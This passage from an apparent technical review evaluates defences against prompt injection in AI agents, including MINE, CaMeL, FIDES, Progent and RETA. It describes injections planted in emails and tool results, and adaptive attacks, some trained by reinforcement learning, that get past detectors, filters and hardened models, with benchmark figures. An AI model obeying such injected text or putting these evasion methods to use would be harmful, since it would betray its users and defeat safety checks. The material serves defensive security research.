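| None | 90.2% | 98.9% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 16.3% | 39.8% | 80.0% | 58.5% |
| RAGDefender | 40.8% | 56.9% | 29.1% | 30.3% |
| MINE | 4.8% | 23.2% | 85.5% | 65.1% |

Against MINE, the attack worked in 33 of the short cases and 161 of the long ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Accuracy fell by 20 points while attack success rose by 18, so most of the extra wrong answers probably came from the model obeying the injection, not from losing the evidence. Under static attacks, MINE had looked almost unaffected by length, and Prompt Sandwiching had improved with length. A developer who tested only static attacks, or only short texts, would have missed the problem.

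The experiment doesn't show that length alone caused the increase. MINE kept eight times as many spans from the long texts, which gave an injection more places to fill. Keeping only five spans from the long texts would help separate the two effects, though the model might then lose the answer. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the added text, which may also be easier or harder to imitate than the original passages.

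MINE was tested against only one attack design on one model, so the results don't show how well it would resist a more persistent attacker. An attacker who tried many versions and kept the most successful might do much better than 23.2 per cent, though another model might resist the same text better. The test also covered only two lengths, which isn't enough to show whether the success rate keeps rising as the text gets longer. The longer version would fill only half a per cent of a million-token window.

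The comparison between defences is also not entirely fair, because the researchers designed part of the attack against MINE and used the same documents to test all the other defences. Those defences never faced an attacker who had adapted to them. MINE gave the most accurate answers, and the researchers call it the only usable defence under this attack.

### The price of discarding text

LC-Inj-SQuAD suits MINE unusually well, because a single sentence always contains the answer. On clean short texts, Llama 70B answered 92.5 per cent of questions correctly without MINE and 92.2 per cent with it. The researchers don't report the same comparison for clean long texts. A clean long text took 0.78 seconds to process with MINE and 1.13 seconds with Prompt Sandwiching, because MINE discards most of the document before the main model processes it.

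Many tasks need far more than 40 spans. A translator needs the entire text, and a lawyer checking a contract for exceptions needs to find every one. If spans average 150 characters, a million tokens of English would contain nearly 40,000 of them, and MINE would keep about 0.1 per cent. Developers could raise the limit, but each additional span would be another opportunity for an injection to get through.

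The paper-review example may be even less suitable. The organisers ask for strengths, weaknesses and a rating, without mentioning the paper's subject. A hidden instruction to give a high rating could therefore look more relevant to their request than the paper's methods or results. Nobody seems to have tested MINE on this task.

Code and tables also cause difficulties. MINE splits text into spans at the ends of sentences, so in a program or a table it may put an injection and useful material in the same span. For the output of software tools, the researchers had to split the text at commas as well. They also kept far more of the text, in its original order so that the agent could follow it. With these changes, attacks on two models succeeded 0.1 and 2.1 per cent of the time, but one model produced a usable response only 90 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent.

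PISanitizer deletes much less, but small deletions can still do damage. On attacked programs, the score for predicting the next line was between 0.35 and 0.40 after filtering, compared with 0.42 for clean code. The filter also doesn't distinguish harmful instructions from ones the user needs. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed from 82 to 71 per cent. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the filter had affected the result, and 11 contained a necessary instruction, such as an instruction on a bill to pay into a particular account. The filter does nothing about false statements that contain no instruction.

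*PARSE* (2026) describes a filter that rewrites documents instead of deleting parts of them. The filter preserves the facts in a document, so it keeps more of the useful content than indiscriminate paraphrasing does. Its developers point out that an attacker could present an instruction as a fact so that the filter preserves it, but they tested only attackers who did not know how the filter worked.

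Discarding text does the least harm when other text can replace it. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (Ghadamyari and Habibi, 2026) describes a small model that screened web pages before another model answered questions from them. In one test, two thirds of the candidate pages were fakes written to mislead. When the filter removed fakes before the software chose the ten best pages, 83 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 28 per cent without a filter. When the filter checked only the ten pages already chosen, too few remained to answer the questions.

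## Tests of systems that track where data came from

Provenance systems assume that some injections will get past detectors and filters and reach the model, so they limit what those injections can cause. Before a tool carries out an action the model proposes, ordinary code checks the action against a policy, and an injection can't influence that code even if it influences the model. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, from Microsoft, both work this way. Progent, from researchers in California and Singapore, is similar but restricts the agent's permissions without tracking sources.

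### One request through CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the budget file. An ordinary agent reads the request and the email in the same context, so an injection in the email could make it send the file to someone else or start a different task. Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023, and he explains what Google DeepMind added to it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

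For this request, the plan would have four steps:

1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, accepting only an email address as the answer.
3. Fetch the budget file.
4. Send the file to that address.

The privileged model finishes the plan before the assistant opens the email, so an injection can't add a step.

A program called an interpreter then runs the plan and labels every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. In this example, the labels might look like this:

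| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Latest email | Its sender (untrusted) | The user and the sender |
| Bob's address | The email, through the quarantined model (untrusted) | The user and the sender |
| Budget file | The user's own drive (trusted) | The user, Bob and two colleagues |

Before step 4, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy allows the assistant to send a file to any known contact who already has permission to read it. The assistant sends the file if the address is Bob's usual one, but asks the user if the address is unknown.

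An attacker who controls the email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's original proposal didn't prevent this. In CaMeL, the wrong address still carries the email's label, so a stranger's address fails the check. The file can still go to the wrong person if the attacker substitutes the address of one of the two colleagues, or if the user approves an unknown address without checking it. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that frequent approval requests wear users down.

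CaMeL's check does not cover some harms. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email, an injection in the email could distort the summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such harms. The designers also showed that CaMeL can leak private data indirectly. If a plan stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, an outsider who can see whether the next step happens learns something about that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's error handling is one of several features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

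### Labels in FIDES and permissions in Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent that chooses one step at a time instead of needing a complete plan at the start. As it works, software keeps a label for each value and one for the whole conversation. When two pieces of data combine, the result takes on the restrictions of both. Combining trusted and untrusted data produces untrusted data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both.

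Under these rules, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but then the conversation takes on the email's label. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on it.

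In the budget file case, the conversation would still be trusted when the agent reached the sending step, but Bob's address would carry the untrusted label of the email it came from. A policy that required a trusted recipient would block the file even if the address was correct, while one that checked only whether the recipient may read the file would allow it to be sent.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent through a policy, a set of rules about which tools it may call and with what inputs, instead of labelling data. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each new policy with the old one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any that add permissions need approval.

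In the budget file example, the first policy might let the agent open only the email and the file. After the agent reads the email, the policy model would propose permission to send email to the address in it, and the user would have to approve. But if the first policy already allows email to any address, limiting that permission to the attacker's address only removes permissions, so it needs no approval. Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but this helps only if the first policy is strict enough.

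### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant injections in what the agent's tools return. Code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Pairing user tasks with attackers' tasks gives 629 attacked cases. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the defence, then with it.

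| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | not given / none | 84% / 77% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 / 0 | 84% / 50% |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% / 1.0% | little change |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the models and the ways of counting differ. CaMeL's figures come from Narisetty and colleagues and cover only the kinds of attack CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent.

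For FIDES, the completion figures are averages over the four settings when there was no attack. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy checks, but its completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an unrestricted agent. Stronger models reduce this loss. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o. The policy checks were essential to its security. When Costa and colleagues switched them off and relied on hidden variables alone, 21 injections succeeded.

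Shi and colleagues approved every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. Progent's first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5 per cent. When a careful reviewer checked each new permission, no attacks succeeded. Adding Progent to Meta SecAlign 70B, a hardened model, reduced attack success from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent.

Both teams corrected AgentDojo's scoring. Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if the policy had blocked the call, the policy permitted the action, or the injection had changed only some text. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. These exclusions match what the systems are meant to do, but a slanted hotel recommendation is much like an inflated rating for a conference paper, and none of the three systems is designed to prevent either.

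### How restrictions build up

The final check doesn't get harder as inputs grow, because it examines only one proposed action and its labels. But those labels can become more restrictive as the agent reads more sources, since each source can add restrictions but never remove them.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect by applying policy checks to a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

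| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

In three of the four settings, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate by more than half. The exception was travel, where many tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted conversation. A single untrusted source can restrict the rest of a run, and in these tests the first file or message often did.

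Hiding text in variables recovered part of the loss except in travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Many of the remaining failures were by design. A banking task may require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, but the agent can no longer make a payment after opening the file. Other failures occurred because the agent read data it didn't need. In one Slack task, it fetched an unnecessary list of channels, which made the rest of the conversation untrusted. A longer run gives an agent more chances to make this mistake.

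Limits on who may read the data build up in the same way. Suppose each of 20 colleagues has a 90 per cent chance of having access to each document, independently of the others. On average, 18 can read one document, but only about two have access to all 20 documents and can therefore read a summary of them (20 × 0.9^20 = 2.4). In a real company, the same people tend to have access to related documents, so the group would shrink more slowly.

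Refusals also waste more work when plans are long. CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so a plan can fail at the last step after all the others have run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It gives each derived value the label of its least trusted input and considers every path through the plan's branches and loops. Some of those paths could never occur, so it may reject safe plans. Rules that depend on an actual value, such as a particular address, can still be checked only while the plan runs.

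In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 per cent of policy changes needed the user's approval. At that rate, a run with 100 changes would interrupt the user about six times. Unpredictable tasks would probably need more approvals.

The quarantined models in CaMeL and FIDES still have to read long documents. If Bob's address is on page 600 of a 900-page file, the quarantined model may miss it or follow an injection, like the models in LongPIBench. The policy check limits the damage from a wrong answer but doesn't make one less likely. None of the AgentDojo tests of these systems varied document length.

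### Influence that leaves no copied text

Software can follow a value from one line of a program to the next, but it can't determine which parts of a long context led a model to write a particular sentence. FIDES therefore cautiously gives everything the planning model writes the label of the whole conversation. Even so, an outsider may be able to infer private information from the order in which the agent calls its tools. Costa and colleagues leave this gap open because closing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action once the agent had read something private.

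In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe NeuroTaint, which tries to work out what influenced an agent from the record of a finished run. They distinguish three cases that are hard to trace. An agent may paraphrase a web page so thoroughly that none of the wording remains. A page may lead the agent to call a different tool, even though none of the page's text appears in the call. Or the agent may save a note in one session and use it days later, when the software no longer has a record of where the note came from.

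NeuroTaint stores the labels with the agent's notes so that they survive between sessions. To find paraphrases, it compares the meaning of each source with the inputs to the agent's actions. It splits long pages into chunks first, because a short injection barely affects the meaning of a whole page. If it finds no match, another model judges whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained only neutral text.

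Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted material influenced an action. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases found, was 0.928. That corresponds to finding about 187 of the 200 real cases and raising about 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES scored 0.522, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every scenario. It must have missed more than a quarter of the real cases.

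The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES because Cai and colleagues built the scenarios around the three kinds of influence that NeuroTaint was designed to find, while FIDES was designed to block actions. In the original FIDES, opening a poisoned search result makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the policy can stop the resulting call without tracing what caused it. The delayed note is a more serious problem because FIDES loses its labels at the end of a session unless the developer stores them.

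NeuroTaint works only after the fact, so it can't stop an action. Its token use may also rise steeply as histories get longer. When several sources could have influenced an action, it tests them one at a time, using an average of 457 tokens per query. With 100 possible sources and 20 actions, that could mean 2,000 queries and about 900,000 tokens, or more if the histories are longer than those in the test. Removing one source at a time can also miss influence when either of two sources would have been enough to produce the action.

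Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) blocks actions during a run. (It is unrelated to AgentSentry, which became less effective on longer runs.) It learns from legitimate runs which sequences of tool calls are normal and where their inputs usually come from. If a proposed action is ambiguous, it checks whether the action's sensitive inputs are familiar values from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn together, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3 per cent of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed 95.1 per cent of legitimate runs.

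In Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry, the agent itself reports where each input came from, so a hijacked agent could report a false source. The system doesn't rely on these reports alone, but self-reporting is weaker than having an interpreter attach the source labels.

Even a perfect record of what influenced an action wouldn't show whether the action was justified. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a review of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false note can cause an action without being evidence for anything. They found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of records from source to action.

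### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead. Its tasks take about 3.5 steps on average, and according to *AgentDyn*, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay a named bill, the agent can plan in advance to open the file and send the money.

The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 tasks that an agent can't fully plan in advance, covering shopping, the code-sharing site GitHub and daily life. They average 7.1 steps, with about 33 tools to choose from. In every task, the agent must follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a request to log in before paying. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, then the attack success rate over 560 attacked cases.

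| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53%, 38% | 52%, 21% | 60%, 12% |
| CaMeL | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Progent | 7%, 2% | 25%, 2% | 13%, 0% |
| DRIFT | 30%, 1% | 37%, 1% | 33%, 3% |

CaMeL completed no tasks, so its perfect security is uninformative here. Its plans can contain branches and loops, but the privileged model has to write them without seeing any of the pages. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 4 of the 60 tasks under Progent and 32 without a defence. The policy model had trouble choosing which of the many tools to allow, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent blocked almost every useful tool.

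DRIFT also starts with a plan but uses a second check to decide whether the agent may depart from it. This allowed it to complete 18 tasks with GPT-4o. *DRIFT* (2025) also reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn. The two sets of results aren't independent, though, because three of the AgentDyn researchers helped build DRIFT.

These conditions were harsh for CaMeL and Progent. Every task required replanning, whereas real work would include some predictable tasks. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, although both systems are designed to ask when a policy is too strict. The results show how the systems perform when nobody is available to answer, which is how many people would like to use agents.

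Meta SecAlign 70B had the best balance of usefulness and security in the test, completing 55 per cent of tasks while 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. But the attack was static, and the model has done much worse against attackers who search for effective wording.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues, of the security company LaunchSafe, argue that CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and similar systems had been tested only on static benchmarks. Detectors and hardened models had also done well on such benchmarks until adaptive attacks defeated most of them. Their claim about the benchmarks is too broad, as they acknowledge later in the paper, because Shi and colleagues had already tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. Those attacks targeted the model that updates the policy and succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of the time, even though the testers approved every new permission.

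Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, using it both to act as the agent and to write the policies. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with every injected task, and ran the experiment three times. Their adaptive attack used a single handwritten template meant to make the policy model permit the harmful action. The table gives attack success rates, with task completion in the last row.

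| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, which did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that this result is consistent with checks outside the model being harder to beat, but doesn't establish that they are. With Progent, each task took about 15 times as many model calls, and the agent completed fewer tasks.

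The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the undefended agent ignored every injection there. Without them, the three averages are 38.7, 6.4 and 4.0 per cent. More seriously, the researchers never tried the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so they can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. They suspect that the wording meant to persuade the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. The results varied little between the three runs, but every run used the same attack, and an attacker who tried hundreds of versions might do much better.

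### How far the design guarantee reaches

The case for these systems rests on their design as well as on tests. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes a system that fixes its policy before any attack begins and enforces it while the model writes each action. An attacker who knows the policy can steer the agent among allowed actions but can't make it produce a forbidden one, and detectors and hardened models offer no comparable guarantee. Rewording the attack doesn't help, because the check doesn't depend on the attacker's text.

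The guarantee holds only if the policy is sound, and choosing a sound policy may again depend on a language model. The same paper tested model-selected policies against an attacker whose automated search used feedback from earlier attempts. The attacker breached about 10 per cent of banking scenarios, more than static attacks did, but none in AgentDojo's other three settings.

Developers can test a policy without relying on the attacker's skill. *Bounded Agents* (2026) treated the model as already taken over by an attacker and inserted the harmful tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate call. No injection could do more to bring about that call. Four of the failures, or 22 per cent, were traced to an incomplete policy. But the harmful calls came from the benchmark, and a real attacker could look for one that the policy allows.

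The guarantee also requires correct labels and a check on every action. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the system may treat untrusted text as the user's own if the user pastes it in, and that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't control an agent's built-in tools when it is used without changing the agent. Attackers who understand these systems would probably look for such gaps instead of refining the wording of their injections.

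Narisetty and colleagues next plan to test an attack that uses only actions the agent is authorised to take. In an example from Liu, Han and colleagues, an agent paid a second refund after reading a false claim. A rule that simply permits refunds would not have stopped it. A stricter rule could allow only one refund per order, but someone would have to think of it before the attack, and it would also block a customer whose first refund really had gone missing.

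## Adaptive attacks on published defences

Detectors, filters and hardened models lack the kind of guarantee that a fixed policy can offer, so the best evidence of their reliability comes from attacks by people who know how they work. Several teams have run such attacks since early 2025, and most of the defences they targeted failed far more often than in static tests. The gap varies widely with what attackers can see, how many attempts they get and how good their methods are.

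### Attackers with the model's weights

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, gave the attacker the full prompts and the weights of both the agent's model and any detector. They tested eight defences on agents built on two small and now old models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 100 test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result. The attack succeeds if the agent then uses the tools the attacker chose. For each case, a program used the weights to search for a string, usually 20 tokens long, that made the injected instruction more effective. Each search took about half an hour on one A100 GPU.

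The original static attack succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the undefended Vicuna agent and 9 per cent against the undefended Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, and further training on examples of failed attacks cut Vicuna's to 12 per cent. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested on each agent. Even with a defence, the Llama agent was therefore more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than it had been to the static attack without one.

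Part of this gap comes from using a stronger attack, and part from adapting it. One of the eight defences blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, which usually includes strings of random-looking tokens. On the Vicuna agent, strings found without regard to this filter succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and strings found by taking it into account succeeded 76 per cent. A detector from ProtectAI flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones on Vicuna and 10 per cent on Llama.

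People who plant text on a web page rarely have the weights of the model that will read it, and they can't prepare a separate string for each user's request. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defence alone, so their results don't show how well several defences would work together.

The adaptive attack succeeded less often on longer inputs. In 16 AgentDojo cases, the Llama agent's context averaged 3,823 tokens, compared with 1,033 in InjecAgent. The adaptive attack succeeded in nine cases with no defence, seven with a warning in the prompt and five with a language model acting as detector. The static attack succeeded in one, one and none. Zhan and colleagues suspect that a longer context makes an effective string harder to find. If so, length hinders this kind of attacker, even though it weakened several defences against static attacks in LongPIBench. But 16 cases are too few to confirm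 this, and the AgentDojo tasks also involved more rounds of tool use.

### Ten injection defences and two jailbreak defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Some of their programs used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. Others had a language model propose attacks and revise the most promising ones. The next table gives the results of these automated attacks on the ten prompt injection defences.

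| Defence | Type | Automated attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Hardened model | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Hardened model | 96% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Second run of the model | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of MELON |
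| DataSentinel | Known-answer detection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against Meta SecAlign. The DataSentinel figure measures something different, because the attacker had to get past the detector and also make the model do another task, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive. The model did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have with no defence.

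The attacks on detectors used the detector's confidence score as feedback after each attempt. Outsiders can see this score only if they can run a copy of the detector. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace notes and did not obviously try to override the user. Nasr and colleagues say the detectors couldn't have caught them without many more false alarms. This agrees with the low scores Biswas found for harmlessly worded instructions inside ordinary documents.

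The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes to the model directly and reads its reply, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that plant text in someone else's inbox. The frequently quoted total of twelve broken defences includes both of these defences.

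People also attacked some of the defences in an online competition with more than 500 participants. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, though these counts are not success rates. On selected scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Hundreds of people against one program is an uneven comparison, but it shows that a defence can withstand a good automated attack and still have weaknesses that people find.

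### Attackers who see only the output

Two studies from Pennsylvania State University used attackers with much less access. The first, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), tested defences against an attacker who could submit text and see how the protected system responded, but had no access to weights or scores. A 4B Qwen3 model rewrote each injection in ten styles, then revised those that failed, depending on whether the defence had blocked them or the protected model had ignored them. Attacks averaged about eight seconds per case.

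The tests covered 1,700 cases from 13 sets of documents. Six of the sets contain long documents, with average lengths of about 8,900 to 19,800. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it is probably characters, because single paragraphs from encyclopedia articles are listed at 706. That would make the long documents roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens on average.

The table separates the long sets from the seven short ones. Each pair gives the success rate of a static attack that combines several known tricks, followed by the adaptive attack's success rate. The last column gives the average score, from 0 to 1, for the user's task on clean long documents.

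| Defence | Short documents | Long documents | Clean score, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85%, 100% | 57%, 99% | 0.48 |
| PISanitizer | 5%, 91% | 3%, 80% | 0.48 |
| PromptArmor | 60%, 98% | 55%, 86% | 0.48 |
| Prompt Guard | 6%, 95% | 47%, 89% | 0.48 |
| PIGuard | 9%, 80% | 37%, 79% | 0.44 |
| DataFilter | 30%, 88% | 13%, 23% | 0.26 |
| DataSentinel | 22%, 65% | 1%, 21% | 0.13 |
| Meta SecAlign 8B | 4%, 19% | 10%, 24% | 0.37 |
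| Attention Tracker | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 0.04 |

PISanitizer is the most instructive case because it shows that developers can test their own defence seriously and still miss the attack that breaks it. The best of the group's earlier adaptive attacks on PISanitizer had succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. The same group's new attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time on long documents and 91 per cent on short ones.

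Length had a large effect on two of the detectors under the static attack. Prompt Guard let through 6 per cent of attacks in short documents and 47 per cent in long ones, while PIGuard let through 9 and 37 per cent, possibly because neither detector processes the later part of a long document. Under the adaptive attack, each detector did badly at both lengths, so the advantage on short documents mostly disappeared.

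DataFilter and DataSentinel seem to resist adaptive attacks much better on long documents. But DataFilter, which deletes suspect text, cut the clean score from 0.48 to 0.26, and DataSentinel cut it to 0.13. Attention Tracker stopped almost every attack by rejecting nearly every document. An attack can't succeed if the model never receives the document, so these low attack success rates aren't evidence of a working defence. Meta SecAlign also lowered the clean score, but it came closest to a reasonable balance between stopping attacks and preserving performance.

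PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove injections. It did not harm clean documents, but it let through more than half of the static attacks. It did better in a separate static test on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model, where it cut attack success from 42 to 6 per cent. However, it also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 52 to 38 per cent.

The comparison with static attacks overstates the effect of adapting, because the static attacker gets one try per case, while the adaptive attacker gets many and succeeds if any of them works. Trying many fixed attacks would probably have produced some of the increase in success rate.

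### How much the attacker's skill matters

The second study from the same university, *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading a test with a weak adaptive attacker can be. The attacker is again a 4B model that sees only the protected model's output, but this time the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 100 questions about short texts, using 15,000 queries to the protected model. It could then write injections for documents it had never seen, without feedback on each one.

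When an attacker is trained by reinforcement learning against a strong defence, most of its early attempts fail, so it has few successes to learn from. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker tended to settle on whatever had worked once and stop exploring. Yin and colleagues changed the training to keep the attempts varied and to give rare successes more weight. This raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign 8B from 5 per cent to 87 per cent. Testing with only the ordinary method could therefore have led to the conclusion that Meta SecAlign resists attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

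The next table compares four attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B. For the two trained attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, it gives the success rate of a single try.

| Attack | Short documents | Long documents | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, combined tricks | 4% | 10% | Not given |
| PIArena's search | 19% | 24% | 194,140 |
| RL-Hammer | 64% | 30% | 47,000 |
| PISmith | 93% | 80% | 32,000 |

With ten tries, PISmith succeeded in at least 99 per cent of cases in every set, long or short. It also needed the fewest queries of the three adaptive attacks, because it learned a general method instead of starting again for each document. PIArena's search used an average of 114 queries per case.

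On long documents, RL-Hammer's success rate fell by more than half, while PISmith's fell much less. A test using only RL-Hammer might therefore have suggested that long documents protect the model. On one set of long documents, RL-Hammer succeeded 1 per cent of the time and PISmith 61 per cent. That is below PISmith's usual rate, but the drop may have little to do with length, because users in this set told the model to give only the answer. When Yin and colleagues added examples from that set and one other to the training, PISmith's average success rate over all 13 sets rose from 87 to 99 per cent.

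PISmith also did well against most of the other defences, this time with Qwen3 4B as the protected model. On long documents, a single try succeeded 90 per cent of the time against PromptArmor, 87 per cent against Prompt Guard and 71 per cent against PIGuard. The rates were lower against DataFilter (30 per cent) and DataSentinel (18 per cent), which did the most damage to clean long documents.

PISmith's success against agents depended on the benchmark. On InjecAgent, a single attempt succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time against each of the four models tested. AgentDojo was harder because the agent also had to choose the right tool and fill in details such as the recipient's address. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025. PISmith raised this to 24 per cent for a single attempt, and to 52 per cent after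 training on a wider range of tasks. The attacker had trained on some of the test tasks, so the rate on entirely new tasks might be lower. Still, the improvement suggests that the 24 per cent result was due more to the attacker's narrow training than to the model's strength.

### A smaller rise, and a defence trained against adaptive attacks

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defences, including Meta SecAlign, MELON and PIGuard, on AgentDojo with six adaptive attacks that used only the agent's visible behaviour. With Qwen3 4B as the agent's model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7 per cent under static attacks and 41.8 per cent under adaptive ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage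 points.

The average for static attacks comes from 420 cases. To save computation, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they call a vulnerable subset. If the agent was easier to attack in those 40 cases, static attacks would have done better there too, and adaptation would explain less of the rise. A rate of 50 per cent measured on 40 cases also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

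On the other hand, 41.8 per cent may understate how badly the defences failed. One of the stronger adaptive attacks, a search that combines and varies earlier attempts, succeeded only 57.5 per cent of the time even against the undefended Qwen model. A 4B agent sometimes lacks the skill for the attacker's task, just as it does for the user's. Compared with that 57.5 per cent baseline, the defences had lost much of their value. The attacks in the later study may also have been weaker, since none of the adaptive ones exceeded 50 per cent against a defence, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo.

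He and colleagues then built RETA, a defence that trains the agent to justify each set of tool calls using only the user's request. Before acting, the agent has to point out any text in the latest tool output meant to redirect it, then check that its next step would make sense without that text. The user's request is a stable basis for comparison because an attacker can't change it, however many times they reword the injection.

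The training attacks come from a second model, which earns rewards both for succeeding and for using approaches that earlier attacks don't cover. In a preliminary experiment, training on less varied attacks protected the agent unevenly. These attacks came from RL-Hammer, which kept producing versions of two patterns. The average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 per cent, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Adding reasoning about the user's task to this training lowered the average to 4.2 per cent, though the adaptive search still succeeded 27.5 per cent of the time.

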